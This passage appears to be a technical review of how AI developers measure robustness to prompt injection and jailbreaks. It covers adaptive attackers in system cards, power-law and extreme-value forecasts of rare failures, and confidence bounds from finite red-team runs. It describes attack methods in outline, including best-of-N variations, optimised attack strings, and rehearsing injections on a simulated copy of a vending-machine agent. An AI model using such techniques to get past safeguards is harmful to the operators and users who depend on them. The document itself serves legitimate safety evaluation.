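Anthropic's system cards quote Nasr and colleagues on the danger of fixed attack sets and include a section on adaptive attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also distinguishes static tests from adaptive ones. However, a test can use an adaptive attacker that has not adapted to the model being tested.

| Test | Where the attacks come from | Does the attacker respond to the tested model? |
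|---|---|---|
| ART (Opus 4.5 and 4.6) | People attacking many models online | No |
| IPI (Opus 5) | People in a competition in early 2026 | No |
| Shade, coding (Opus 5) | Program that practised on earlier models | Not while it was practising |
| Shade, graphical interface (Opus 4.6 and 5) | Program tuned to the test scenarios | Yes |
| Web browser (Opus 5) | Professional red-teamers | Apparently not |
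| Multi-turn jailbreaks (GPT-6 Astra) | Automated attackers | Yes, after each reply |

The coding test for Opus 5 falls between the two kinds. Shade practised on the same 40 scenarios but against older models, and Gray Swan then used the result on Opus 5. Anthropic reports that 0.56% of attempts succeeded, compared with 7.03% for Opus 4.8. The lower rate may partly reflect a real gain in robustness and partly an attacker that had learned to attack other models. Only practice against Opus 5 itself would show how much each contributed.

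Earlier Claude cards included a live bug bounty, in which people attacked the newest model directly. Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published that model's card, so the card's first version has no test in which people outside Anthropic could study Opus 5's responses and design new injections for it.

OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test lets the attacker change its approach after each answer. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of $n$ attempts. OpenAI plots the pass rate against $n$. This rate is one minus the rate of attacker success within $k$ attempts, where $k = n$. OpenAI sensibly tested the model with different attackers from those used to train it.

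### When a stronger attacker arrives

Even a test that is adaptive in every sense can badly underestimate the risk. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Shade's attack success rate against Opus 4.5 in a graphical interface was 0.0% after 200 attempts. The model had no added safeguards but was using extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before acting. Anthropic said it would develop stronger attackers.

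Three months later, Gray Swan supplied a more powerful version of the attacker, and Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 again alongside Opus 4.6. This time 28.0% of attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 78.6% of the scenarios within 200 attempts. Anthropic had tested Opus 4.5 in the same mode and with the same number of attempts as before, so the earlier result of zero, though accurate for the first attacker, was nearly worthless as an estimate of the worst case.

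The coding results may have a similar history. Shade never succeeded against Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but in the July card it broke Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 scenarios with extended thinking and in 38 without it. Either the newer model was weaker or the attacker had improved, and there is no way to tell which because the July table leaves out Opus 4.6.

Graphical interfaces may well be riskier than coding environments, but Opus 4.6's scores of 0% in coding and 78.6% in a graphical interface are weak evidence for it. VentureBeat contrasted the two scores and described the change as moving the same attack from one setting to the other. However, the tests have different scenarios, and the graphical one used the strengthened attacker. On the original version of the graphical test, Opus 4.6 with extended thinking had also scored 0%.

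Anthropic expects real attacks to succeed less often than Shade does, because the test scenarios are simple, the agent always comes across the injection, and the attacker can practise on the exact situation. Real attackers usually don't know how an operator has set up an agent, and each failed attempt increases the risk of detection.

An attacker can sometimes get around both problems by practising on a copy. OpenAI describes an attack by GPT-Red on an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and refined its attacks on a simulated agent that closely resembled the real one. It then attacked the live machine and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, getting the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. GPT-Red had unusually good information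 about its target. A criminal would have to guess more of the design, but might be able to build a close enough copy of a widely sold product that anyone can install.

### Safeguards on and off

Developers often add defences around a model, and a test can include them or leave them out. In the coding test, Anthropic also ran Opus 5 with probes that inspect whatever a tool returns before the model acts on it. Shade succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios without the probes and in 4 with them. In the browser test, attacks succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios against Opus 5 alone and in none when Anthropic added the probes and a second filter that blocks dangerous actions. For Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, safeguards reduced the attack success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

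The figures with safeguards are relevant to a company that buys the finished product, and those without are relevant to one that builds its own agent on the bare model. Both need to know whether the attacker could adapt to the safeguards as well as to the model. An attacker that has practised only against the bare model may fail against an unfamiliar filter, as the standard injections did against PIGuard, and the filter's measured benefit will then be too large.

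Small differences may also be due to chance. With probes enabled, Shade successfully attacked Claude Mythos 5 in 11 coding scenarios, compared with 8 without them, but a slightly smaller share of its attempts succeeded. The probes are unlikely to have helped the attacker, and a few chance successes in new scenarios are enough to raise the count.

### Comparing one developer with another

In the IPI comparison, Anthropic tested Claude models without added safeguards but tested its rivals' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. Any such safeguards would have favoured the rivals, so they can't explain why Claude models came out ahead. Among the rivals' models, Meta's Muse Spark did best, with an attack success rate of 16.5% within fifteen attempts.

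The choice of attacks matters more. GPT-5.6 comes in three variants, Sol, Terra and Luna, of which Sol is the most capable. Anthropic's IPI results and OpenAI's own tests for hidden injections, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports them, rank the three in opposite orders:

| Model | IPI, within 15 attempts | OpenAI's tests, share of attempts |
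|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | 2.94% |

Sol is the most robust variant in the first set of figures, and Luna is the most robust in the second. The differences in OpenAI's column are small, whereas Luna's rate in the IPI column is more than twice Sol's. People wrote the IPI attacks, while OpenAI's tests use GPT-Red, which also produced attacks for training GPT-5.6. All three variants may have learned to resist GPT-Red about equally well but still differ in how they respond to human attackers. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the pattern, and the defence that He and colleagues trained had a similar weakness.

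The same concern applies to GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI again used its GPT-Red method both to train the model and to test it. OpenAI reports that resistance to hidden injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79% of queries. The figure is also an average over single queries. If every query had the same 0.21% chance of a successful attack, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 19% of the time.

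Developers also choose which results to publish. In early 2026, VentureBeat compared the latest cards from three companies. Anthropic gave success rates by type of agent, by number of attempts, and with and without safeguards. OpenAI gave benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 but didn't show how they changed over repeated attempts. Google reported Gemini 3's improvements over older models but gave no absolute rates. A company that publishes a 78.6% attack success rate can look worse than one that publishes no comparable figure. OpenAI has since disclosed more by plotting jailbreak results against the attacker's budget.

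Both companies have also dropped tests once their models failed them too rarely for the results to be informative. Anthropic replaced ART with the IPI benchmark, and OpenAI retired two of its older injection tests. This is good practice, since a test that every new model passes can't be used to compare them, but it also means that readers can't track scores on the same test across many models.

An outside tester can solve some of these problems. After the 2025 competition, the organisers gave each developer the attacks on its own models and on open models, and gave all the attacks to the British and American government institutes. A developer can use its share to train its next model, which may then resist those attacks without being much safer against new ones. The institutes can replay attacks the developer has never seen, or write new ones for the model they are testing, as CAISI did in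 2025.

However, developers can't investigate their models' failures on a test that is kept secret from them. Gray Swan ran ART without showing Anthropic the scenarios or the model's responses. Opus 4.6 failed more often within 100 attempts with extended thinking (21.7%) than without it (14.8%). Anthropic had seen the opposite in earlier models, but it couldn't look at the failures to find out why.

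## Forecasting rare failures from a small sample of attacks

The system cards described above stop at 100 or 200 attempts. Someone with a script can make 10,000, and popular models answer billions of queries a day. Testers can't run that many, so several researchers have tried to use much smaller samples to forecast the results. Their forecasts depend on how much the scenarios differ in difficulty, and they assume that the attacker keeps producing attacks the same way.

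### Why success slows down

Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds in a given scenario, and let $f(p)$ describe how $p$ varies across scenarios. If attempts are independent, the share of scenarios in which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is the repetition formula averaged over $f$:

$$P(k) = \int_0^1 \big[1-(1-p)^k\big]\, f(p)\, dp$$

As in the system cards, the result is lower than the value the formula gives for the average $p$. Attacks succeed on the easy scenarios within a few attempts, and further attempts on those scenarios add nothing. The remaining scenarios are mostly hard ones, so new successes become rarer even though no scenario has become harder.

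Suppose that 63% of scenarios fail with probability 0.0746 per attempt and the other 37% never fail. Suppose instead that the 37% fail with probability 0.0001 per attempt. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeds at least once.

| Attempts | 37% never fail | 37% fail with probability 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 63.3% |
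| 10,000 | 63.0% | 86.4% |

Up to 100 attempts, the two cases look the same, and both resemble the rates Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5 on the ART benchmark. In a test with 40 scenarios, about 15 would be of the hard kind. If each had a 0.0001 chance of failing per attempt, a tester who made 100 attempts on each would still have an 86% chance of seeing no failures. The tester would probably conclude these scenarios were safe, but an attacker with 10,000 attempts on each would break most of them.

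### Where power laws come from

Scenarios in most benchmarks span a range of difficulties rather than falling into two groups. After $k$ attempts, the attacker has broken nearly all scenarios with $p$ well above $1/k$ and very few with $p$ well below it. The share still unbroken is therefore roughly the share with $p$ below $1/k$, so the results for large $k$ depend on how many scenarios have a $p$ close to zero.

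To make this exact, suppose that $f(p)$ is close to $C p^{b-1}$ when $p$ is small, where $C$ and $b$ are positive constants. For small $p$, $(1-p)^k$ is close to $e^{-kp}$. Substituting $u = kp$ gives the unbroken share:

$$1-P(k) \approx C\int_0^\infty e^{-kp}\, p^{\,b-1}\, dp = C\,k^{-b}\int_0^\infty e^{-u}\, u^{\,b-1}\, du = C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

The last integral, written $\Gamma(b)$, depends only on $b$, so the unbroken share falls as a power of $k$. If $b = 0.3$, ten times as many attempts cut it in half. If $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $b = 1$ and the unbroken share is exactly $1/(k+1)$. In that case 1% of scenarios are still unbroken after 99 attempts, whereas practically none would be if every scenario had $p = 0.5$, the same average.

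Hughes, Price and colleagues found this pattern in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) before anyone had explained it for jailbreaks. In best-of-N sampling, the attacker tries up to $N$ random variations of one harmful request, for example with scrambled letters or odd capitalisation, and stops when one works. The attacker learns nothing from refusals. With up to 10,000 variations per request, the attack worked for 89% of 159 harmful requests on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Sonnet, sending each plain request once worked for 0.6%.

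The random changes matter because repeating the same text to a nearly deterministic model hardly counts as a new attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends counting the distinct responses to each request and dividing by $N$. If the result is far below 1, many of the attempts were effectively duplicates.

Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve $-\log(\text{success rate}) = aN^{-b}$ to their results. When the success rate is close to 1, the left side nearly equals the unbroken share, so the curve is the power law derived above. Using only the first 1,000 variations, they forecast the success rate at 10,000 variations with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. The forecasts were consistently too low for models that ended up with high success rates.

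In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the curve. They reanalysed the same jailbreaking data and found that the chance of still having failed after $k$ attempts falls exponentially for each individual request, as the repetition formula predicts, and follows a power law only when averaged across requests. They also proved the converse of the derivation, that under mild conditions a power law in the average requires $f(p)$ to behave like $p^{b-1}$ near zero.

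This also explains an exception. Attack success against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Every request had broken that model within the budget, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the curve.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws may be common partly because benchmark designers choose tasks with a spread of difficulty. If so, $b$ describes the benchmark as well as the model, and a developer can't assume that the same value applies to real attackers' requests.

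They also propose a better way to estimate $b$. The tester fits a distribution to the success rates of individual requests and counts how many never succeeded, instead of fitting a line to the average. On synthetic data, this reduced the relative error about tenfold. The improvement may be smaller on real data, which need not follow a power law. For the 37% in the example above, no fitting method could distinguish a success rate of 0 from one of 0.0001 using 100 attempts without assuming something about the shape of the distribution.

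### When an attack changes the shape of the curve

A stronger attack can do more than raise the curve. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, compared plain harmful requests with the same requests plus a string optimised to weaken the model's refusals. They call this injection, although the attacker adds the string to their own request rather than hiding it in a document. They found that the unbroken share after $k$ attempts follows

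$$1-P(k) \approx C\,k^{-\nu}\,e^{-\mu k}$$

Here $e^{-\mu}$ is the least upper bound, across requests, on the chance of a safe answer in a single attempt. Without the string, some requests almost always get a safe answer, so $\mu$ is zero and only the power law remains. Adding the string gives even the safest request a real chance of failing on each attempt, so the exponential term dominates.

On a small Llama model, the highest chance of a safe answer on any request fell to about 0.9 with the attack string, so at most $0.9^{50}$, or 0.5%, of requests could survive 50 attempts. A forecast based on requests without the string would have had the wrong form as well as the wrong constants. On a stronger GPT model, however, success still followed a power law under attack. Halder and colleagues conclude that the form of the curve depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety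 training. They used strings meant to work on many requests or models, and they note that strings tailored to one model could be more effective.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the power law and the explanation of the exponential. In tests on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Making ten times as many attempts leaves 79% of the remaining requests unbroken when the exponent is 0.1, but 1% when it is 2. A power law fitted to early attempts will therefore underestimate the attacker's later success, which would explain why the forecasts by Hughes and colleagues were too low for the weaker models.

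Biroli attributes the exponential decline to the finite size of the benchmark. Once the attacker has broken every request except the hardest, the average depends on that request alone, and its chance of surviving falls exponentially. In random subsets drawn from 400 requests, larger subsets reached this stage later, as expected if this explanation is correct.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart with a few hundred requests. An optimised string makes the hardest request easier to break, so the attack has broken all the benchmark's requests sooner, whether or not harder ones exist outside it. The explanations differ on whether the exponential would continue on an unlimited supply of new requests, and a much larger benchmark would help to settle this.

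Biroli also uses a sample of 100 variations of each request to forecast results for 10,000. On two Qwen models, the unbroken share was typically within a factor of about 1.2 of the forecast, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for a rival method. However, the sample included 300 answers to each variation, or 30,000 per request, while the test used one answer to each of the 10,000 variations. The forecast therefore covered many more variations than the sample but didn't save any queries.

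Results at this scale also depend on the judge. In an audit of answers from one of the Qwen models, people agreed with only 14% of the failures that the main judge flagged. With a stricter judge, whose flags were right 79% of the time, the attack success rate was much lower, and up to 43 of the 400 requests never produced a failure. The forecasts remained accurate with either judge, but they predict how often that judge would flag a failure rather than how often the model would do harm.

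### The most dangerous query in a hundred thousand

The curves above show how many requests eventually fail. A developer may instead want to know how dangerous the single worst query will be once a model is widely used. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this from a few hundred queries, even if the model refused all of them.

A single refusal reveals little about how likely a query is to produce a harmful answer. If a tester samples one answer per query, a query with a one-in-a-hundred chance of producing a harmful answer will usually end in refusal, just like one with a one-in-a-million chance. Jones and colleagues therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is a specific sentence, the tester can calculate this from the probabilities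 the model assigns to each word, without generating any answers. The tester can then tell a probability of 0.0001 from zero, which would take thousands of attempts by sampling.

The forecast uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century. For a wide range of distributions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three general patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel and apply it as follows:

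1. Measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each query in a sample of $m$ queries.
2. Convert each to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$ and has no upper limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least $\psi$.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in $n$ would reach, where $n$ is the number of queries expected in use.

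If the line is $\log(\text{share}) = c - a\psi$, setting the share to $1/n$ gives $\psi_n = (\log n + c)/a$. Converted back to probabilities, this is

$$-\log p_n = e^{-c/a}\, n^{-1/a}$$

so the negative logarithm of the worst query's probability falls as a power of the number of queries.

Suppose the line shows that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. The negative base-10 logarithm of the probability has dropped by a third, from 6 to 4. If it drops by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst query has a probability of about 0.002 among 10,000 queries, 0.017 among 100,000 and 0.065 among a million. A test that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have produced only refusals. But an attacker who found the worst of the million queries and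 repeated it 50 times would have a 97% chance of at least one success.

The worst query isn't the only source of risk. If the $n$ queries each get one answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

This can be high even when every $p_i$ is tiny, because small chances add up over many queries, as they do over repeated attempts. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total, drawing probabilities from both the sample and the extended line.

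### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main test, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. It followed the same instructions for every query on a topic and saw none of the tested models' answers. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions. The largest extrapolation was from 100 queries to 90,000, a factor of 900.

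The forecasts of the worst query's probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. With larger samples of 1,000 queries, the average error fell to between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude, depending on the length of the forecast.

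A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the ten highest scores. Underestimates are worse for safety than overestimates. The bell curve depends mostly on typical queries, which provide little information about the rare ones that matter here.

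These tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key term. The average forecasting error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5, partly because the probabilities were higher and had less room to vary.

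In some of these cases, no query in the sample had an elicitation probability above 0.5, but one in the larger set did. The forecast predicted this three times out of four and would have given false reassurance the rest of the time. A developer who assumed that the worst query in the sample was the worst possible would have missed every case.

The method also worked on behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business might give a model, and measured how likely each was to make Claude choose a power-seeking or similar answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. When averaged over groups of ten questions, though, the forecasts were no better than the bell curve's. A multiple-choice answer may also be a poor guide to what a model would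 do in practice.

### Planning a search for attacks

A forecast can also help a tester decide how to spend a budget. Suppose one attacking model writes better queries than another but costs more. The tester could sample a few hundred queries from each, forecast the best query each would find with the whole budget, and then pay for only the model with the better forecast.

Jones and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that Sonnet cost 10 to 100 times as much per query. Over 223 combinations of sample size, budget and price, choosing the attacker by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. This is a modest but useful improvement for a method that needs only a small trial. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, and the choice therefore mattered most, the forecast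 was right 79% of the time. The forecasts tended to be too high, especially over longer ranges, which would favour the cheaper model because the same budget buys more queries to it.

### When the attacker learns

All these forecasts assume that later attacks come from the same distribution as the sample, but an adaptive attacker deliberately changes that distribution. A forecast from early rounds treats each scenario's chance of failing as constant, though the attacker's learning can raise it at any point.

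In the earlier example, suppose the attacker's chance of success in the hard 37% of scenarios starts at 0.0001 per attempt. After 100 attempts, the attacker discovers a new approach that raises this to 0.05. The forecast success rate for 200 attempts is 63.7%, but the attacker reaches 99.8%. Fitting a better curve or testing more scenarios wouldn't have helped, because the first 100 attempts contain no sign of the discovery.

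Extreme-value theory has the same limitation. If one query in 10,000 uses a much better method than the rest, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one, so the ten highest scores will usually come from the ordinary method. If attackers then share the better method and all switch to it, the line fitted to those scores will describe attacks that people no longer make.

Even a change to the attack that involves no learning can make a forecast obsolete. Hughes and colleagues combined their random variations with an existing technique that fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. This reduced the number of variations needed to break 74% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274. The original curve would have been a reasonable forecast for the original attack, but would have greatly underestimated the success of the combined one.

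An attacker can also improve by choosing better among known attacks. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) tests attackers that keep track of which jailbreaks have worked and use those more often. With the 60 most effective jailbreaks removed from the list, these attackers still succeeded about 50% of the time on average across 15 models, compared with about 20% for an attacker that chose at random. A forecast based on random choice would have been too low only because the attacker chose differently from the same list.

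A forecast based on fresh starts can also overestimate an adaptive attacker's success. It would have done so for Google's misuse detector for Gemini, against which the adaptive attacker did worse than fresh starts. But testers can't assume that attackers will stay weak, as Anthropic found when Gray Swan upgraded its attacker.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts only on attackers that don't adapt, and left changes in the query source to later work. Biroli likewise excludes attacks that improve step by step, such as GCG and PAIR. The accuracy figures above therefore don't apply to attackers like those used by Nasr and colleagues or in Security Arena.

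A tester could extend the method by treating each adaptive campaign as a single draw. If the attacker starts each campaign with no memory of the others, the campaigns come from a fixed distribution even though the attempts within them don't. The tester could then estimate each scenario's chance of failing in one campaign and forecast the result of a thousand campaigns. This would multiply the number of attempts needed by the length of a campaign, and the forecast would still fail if the attacker carried lessons from one campaign to the next.

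Searching directly for the worst attack avoids extrapolation, but Jones and colleagues point out that it can find failures too rare to occur in normal use and miss others by searching in the wrong place. They suggest also using their forecasts after release, by tracking the highest elicitation probability in real traffic and refitting the line as new queries arrive. This would pick up a new kind of attack once people began using it on the live system, but it would give no warning of an attacker who practised on a private copy and succeeded at the first attempt.

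## What a finite sample of adversarial interactions can guarantee

Forecasts of rare failures rely on assumptions about untried attacks. A tester can get a guarantee with a known chance of error by limiting the claim to one particular attacker.

### One attacker and 300 clean runs

The tester finishes searching for attacks and freezes the resulting attacker. It can be a single message or a program that adapts during a campaign, as long as nobody changes it afterwards. The tester then runs it $n$ times on held-out interactions, starting each run from the same state with no memory of the others.

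If the attacker's true success probability is $p$, the chance of $n$ runs without a success is $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 runs without a successful attack, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attacker's success rate is just under 1%, and 299 is the smallest number of runs that puts the bound below 1%. An attacker that succeeds at least 1% of the time would fail in all 300 runs less than 5% of the time. The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound over many tests, not the probability that this attacker's success rate is below 1%.

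One success in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the tester would need 473 runs with only one success to get back to 1%. The tester also has to fix the number of runs beforehand, because extending the test only after a bad result produces bounds that are wrong more than 5% of the time.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of bound to a model answering one fixed prompt many times. It splits the permitted error between an upper and a lower bound, so 300 harmless answers would give an upper bound of 1.2%. In the paper's example, the model gave no harmful answers at one randomness setting and four at a higher setting, so a bound measured at one setting doesn't apply to another.

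A tester can also compute a lower bound with no sampling error. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so the tester can search for harmful answers by any method and add up the probabilities of the distinct ones found. The total can't exceed the true probability of a harmful answer, even if the search misses many of them.

### What counts as one run

Each campaign by an adaptive attacker counts as one trial, however many attempts it contains. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur (2026), of the security company APIsec's research group, explains that an expert who makes a hundred attempts and bases each on the last has run one trial. To bound the success rate of a 15-round attacker below 1%, a tester therefore needs about 300 campaigns, or 4,500 attempts.

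A bound on single attempts guarantees much less. In Security Arena, attackers had no successes in 315 first rounds against Claude Opus 4.6, which gives an upper bound of 0.95% on their average success rate in one round. They still won 7.9% of battles within 15 rounds.

Runs on the same task also tend to have the same result. Suppose a tester makes 25 runs on each of 12 tasks. The 300 runs support a bound on the average over those 12 tasks, but they provide less information about other tasks of the same kind. If $m$ is the number of runs per task and $\rho$ the correlation between results on one task, a standard correction divides the number of runs by

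$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With $m = 25$ and $\rho = 0.1$ this is 3.4, so the 300 runs are equivalent to about 88 independent ones and the bound rises to roughly 3.3%. Kaur regards this as an approximation and recommends modeling the correlation statistically where it matters.

Published results can leave it unclear whether a failure rate counts prompts or responses. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and its model card for Claude 2 reported that four of the prompts had drawn a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that draw such a response (0.33% to 3.09% at 95% confidence) but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is what users would encounter.

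### Twenty attackers

Suppose a tester runs 20 attackers 300 times each and reports a success rate below 1% for every attacker that never succeeds. If each attacker's true rate is exactly 1%, each has a 4.9% chance of never succeeding, and the tester has a 63% chance of reporting at least one false bound.

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of attackers. For 20 attackers at 95% confidence overall, each gets an error of 0.25%, and the required number of clean runs is

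$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05/20)}{\ln(0.99)} \approx 596.2$$

That means about 600 runs per attacker, or 12,000 in total. The number per attacker grows slowly, to 986 for a thousand attackers, so the total grows slightly faster than the number of attackers.

The correction is unnecessary if the tester decides beforehand to make only one claim, that all 20 attackers have rates below 1%, and to make it only if all 20 records are clean. Then 300 runs per attacker are enough. If any attacker's rate is 1% or more, that attacker alone has less than a 5% chance of a clean record, so the chance of a false claim is also below 5%. The correction is necessary when the tester wants a bound for each attacker regardless of the others' results, or picks out the good results afterwards.

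In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) select good results in this way to choose a defence, a language model that follows written instructions to block or allow each request. They generated 20 sets of instructions from training data, then tested them on separate data with the Bonferroni correction. Among the sets whose upper bound on missed attacks was below a chosen limit, they picked the one that blocked the fewest legitimate requests. Every chosen set stayed within its limit on a third dataset. In four of the 12 prompt-injection settings, none of the 20 sets qualified, so they chose none.

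A search usually works better when it can use such test results, but reusing the same test data would eventually invalidate the bounds. Jawad and colleagues therefore limit the information the search receives. For each new set of instructions, their program first computes a bound from the training data. If the bound from the test data is lower, the search receives only confirmation that the check succeeded. Otherwise it receives a rounded figure, which uses up part of a fixed allowance, and the search stops when the allowance runs out. With this method they found qualifying instructions in all 12 settings.

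### The best attacker looks better than it is

A tester with 20 attackers may want to measure only the strongest. The runs used to choose it will usually overstate its success rate, so the tester needs held-out interactions to estimate that rate.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the excess. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the measured scores of $K$ candidates, $h^2$ the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $\kappa_K$ the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. If the candidates are compared on fresh runs, the best score overstates the winner's true value by an average of

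$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Suppose all 20 attackers have a true success rate of 20% and the tester runs each one 50 times. Then $h^2$ is zero, $\sigma$ is about 5.7 percentage points and $\kappa_{20}$ is about 1.87. The highest observed success rate will be about 31% on average, 11 points above the true rate.

The bias is noticeable even with very few candidates. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes a search that revised the software around a language model, testing two candidates per round. Three of the accepted versions scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when the search chose them, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 in new runs. In another search, one lucky score set the standard so high that the program rejected the next eight candidates. To address this, the researchers measured each accepted version again before judging the next candidate. An attack search that keeps only improvements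 could get stuck in the same way.

New runs give an unbiased estimate for the chosen attacker, but another attacker in the pool may still be stronger. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on choosing between options in randomised experiments, likewise distinguishes the gap between an estimate and the chosen option's true value from the gap between that estimate and the best option's true value. A tester who chooses one attacker from 20 and then measures it in 300 new runs doesn't need to correct for the selection, but those runs don't bound the strength of the other 19.

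### Upper bounds for the attackers tested

All of these upper bounds apply only to the attackers tested, not to the whole attacker class. Shade had zero successes in Anthropic's first graphical-interface test of Claude Opus 4.5. A bound based on that result might have been correct for that version of Shade, but it would not have applied to the stronger version that followed.

Testing randomly chosen attackers can bound the average success rate but not the worst-case risk. Suppose a tester draws 300 attackers at random from some source, runs each once and sees no successes. The average success rate of attackers from that source is then below 1% at 95% confidence. But one attacker in a thousand might still succeed every time, which would make the worst-case risk 100%.

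Jawad and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes future attacks come from the same mix as the test data, and that it doesn't cover adaptive adversaries. They also tried an attacker that sends up to 100 random variations of each attack. Instructions that they had certified at a 10% limit missed at most 7% of attacks, while those from one ordinary optimiser missed 80% within 40 variations. This is encouraging for the certified instructions, but the result covers only this attacker.

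### A bound over every permitted action

A tester can establish a bound for a whole class if they can determine, for each case, whether any permitted action would succeed. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) uses this check to bound the risk of a design, such as a prediction rule, from the same data used to build it.

Write $z$ for a case and $A_z$ for the set of things an adversary could turn it into. The adversarial risk of a design $\theta$ is

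$$\mathrm{Risk}_A(\theta) = \Pr\{\,\text{some } \tilde z \in A_z \text{ makes } \theta \text{ fail}\,\}$$

The probability is over new cases, and within each case the adversary gets the best available action. To build a robust design, the developer fits $\theta$ to a finite number of altered versions of each case. The adversarial complexity $k$ is then the number of the $N$ cases in the data for which at least one of these holds:

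- some action in $A_z$ makes the finished design fail
- one of the versions used to build the design lies exactly on the edge between success and failure

The first condition counts failures, and the second measures how closely the developer fitted the design to these particular cases. A design that depends on many of them is more likely to fail on new ones. If the developer used versions outside $A_z$, the count also includes cases where any of those versions makes the design fail.

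For a permitted error $\beta$ and $k < N$, the bounds are the two values of $r$ below 1 that satisfy

$$\frac{\beta}{6N}\left[3\sum_{j=k}^{N-1}\binom{j}{k}(1-r)^{j-N}+\sum_{j=N+1}^{4N}\binom{j}{k}(1-r)^{j-N}\right]=\binom{N}{k}$$

With confidence $1-\beta$, the adversarial risk lies between the two values. If the smaller value is negative, the lower bound is zero. As $N$ grows, both bounds approach $k/N$.

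In one example, Campi and colleagues fit a band around 500 data points, and the design fails when a new point falls outside the band. All 500 points are inside and seven touch the edge, so without an adversary the complexity is 7 and the risk is at most 5.5%, with 99.99% confidence. If an adversary can move each point anywhere within a small disk around it, it can push 24 of the 500 points outside the band. The complexity is then 24, and the adversarial risk is between 1.6% and 11%.

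To make the band more robust, they fit it to five versions of each point: the original and four on the edge of its disk. The complexity against the same adversary falls to 7 and the upper bound to 5.5%, but the band is 13% wider. Seven disks still extend slightly beyond the band because it only has to contain the five versions of each point, but the bound covers every point in every disk.

The researchers also tried the method on data from NASA test flights of a model aircraft, attributing differences between flights to the adversary. The bounds on adversarial risk were 4.8% to 12.0% for an ordinary band and 0.2% to 2.9% for a robust one. Estimates from later flights, 7.6% and 1.4% respectively, fell within these bounds. This check is rough because the researchers multiplied the failure rate on single data points by four to account for the four later flights.

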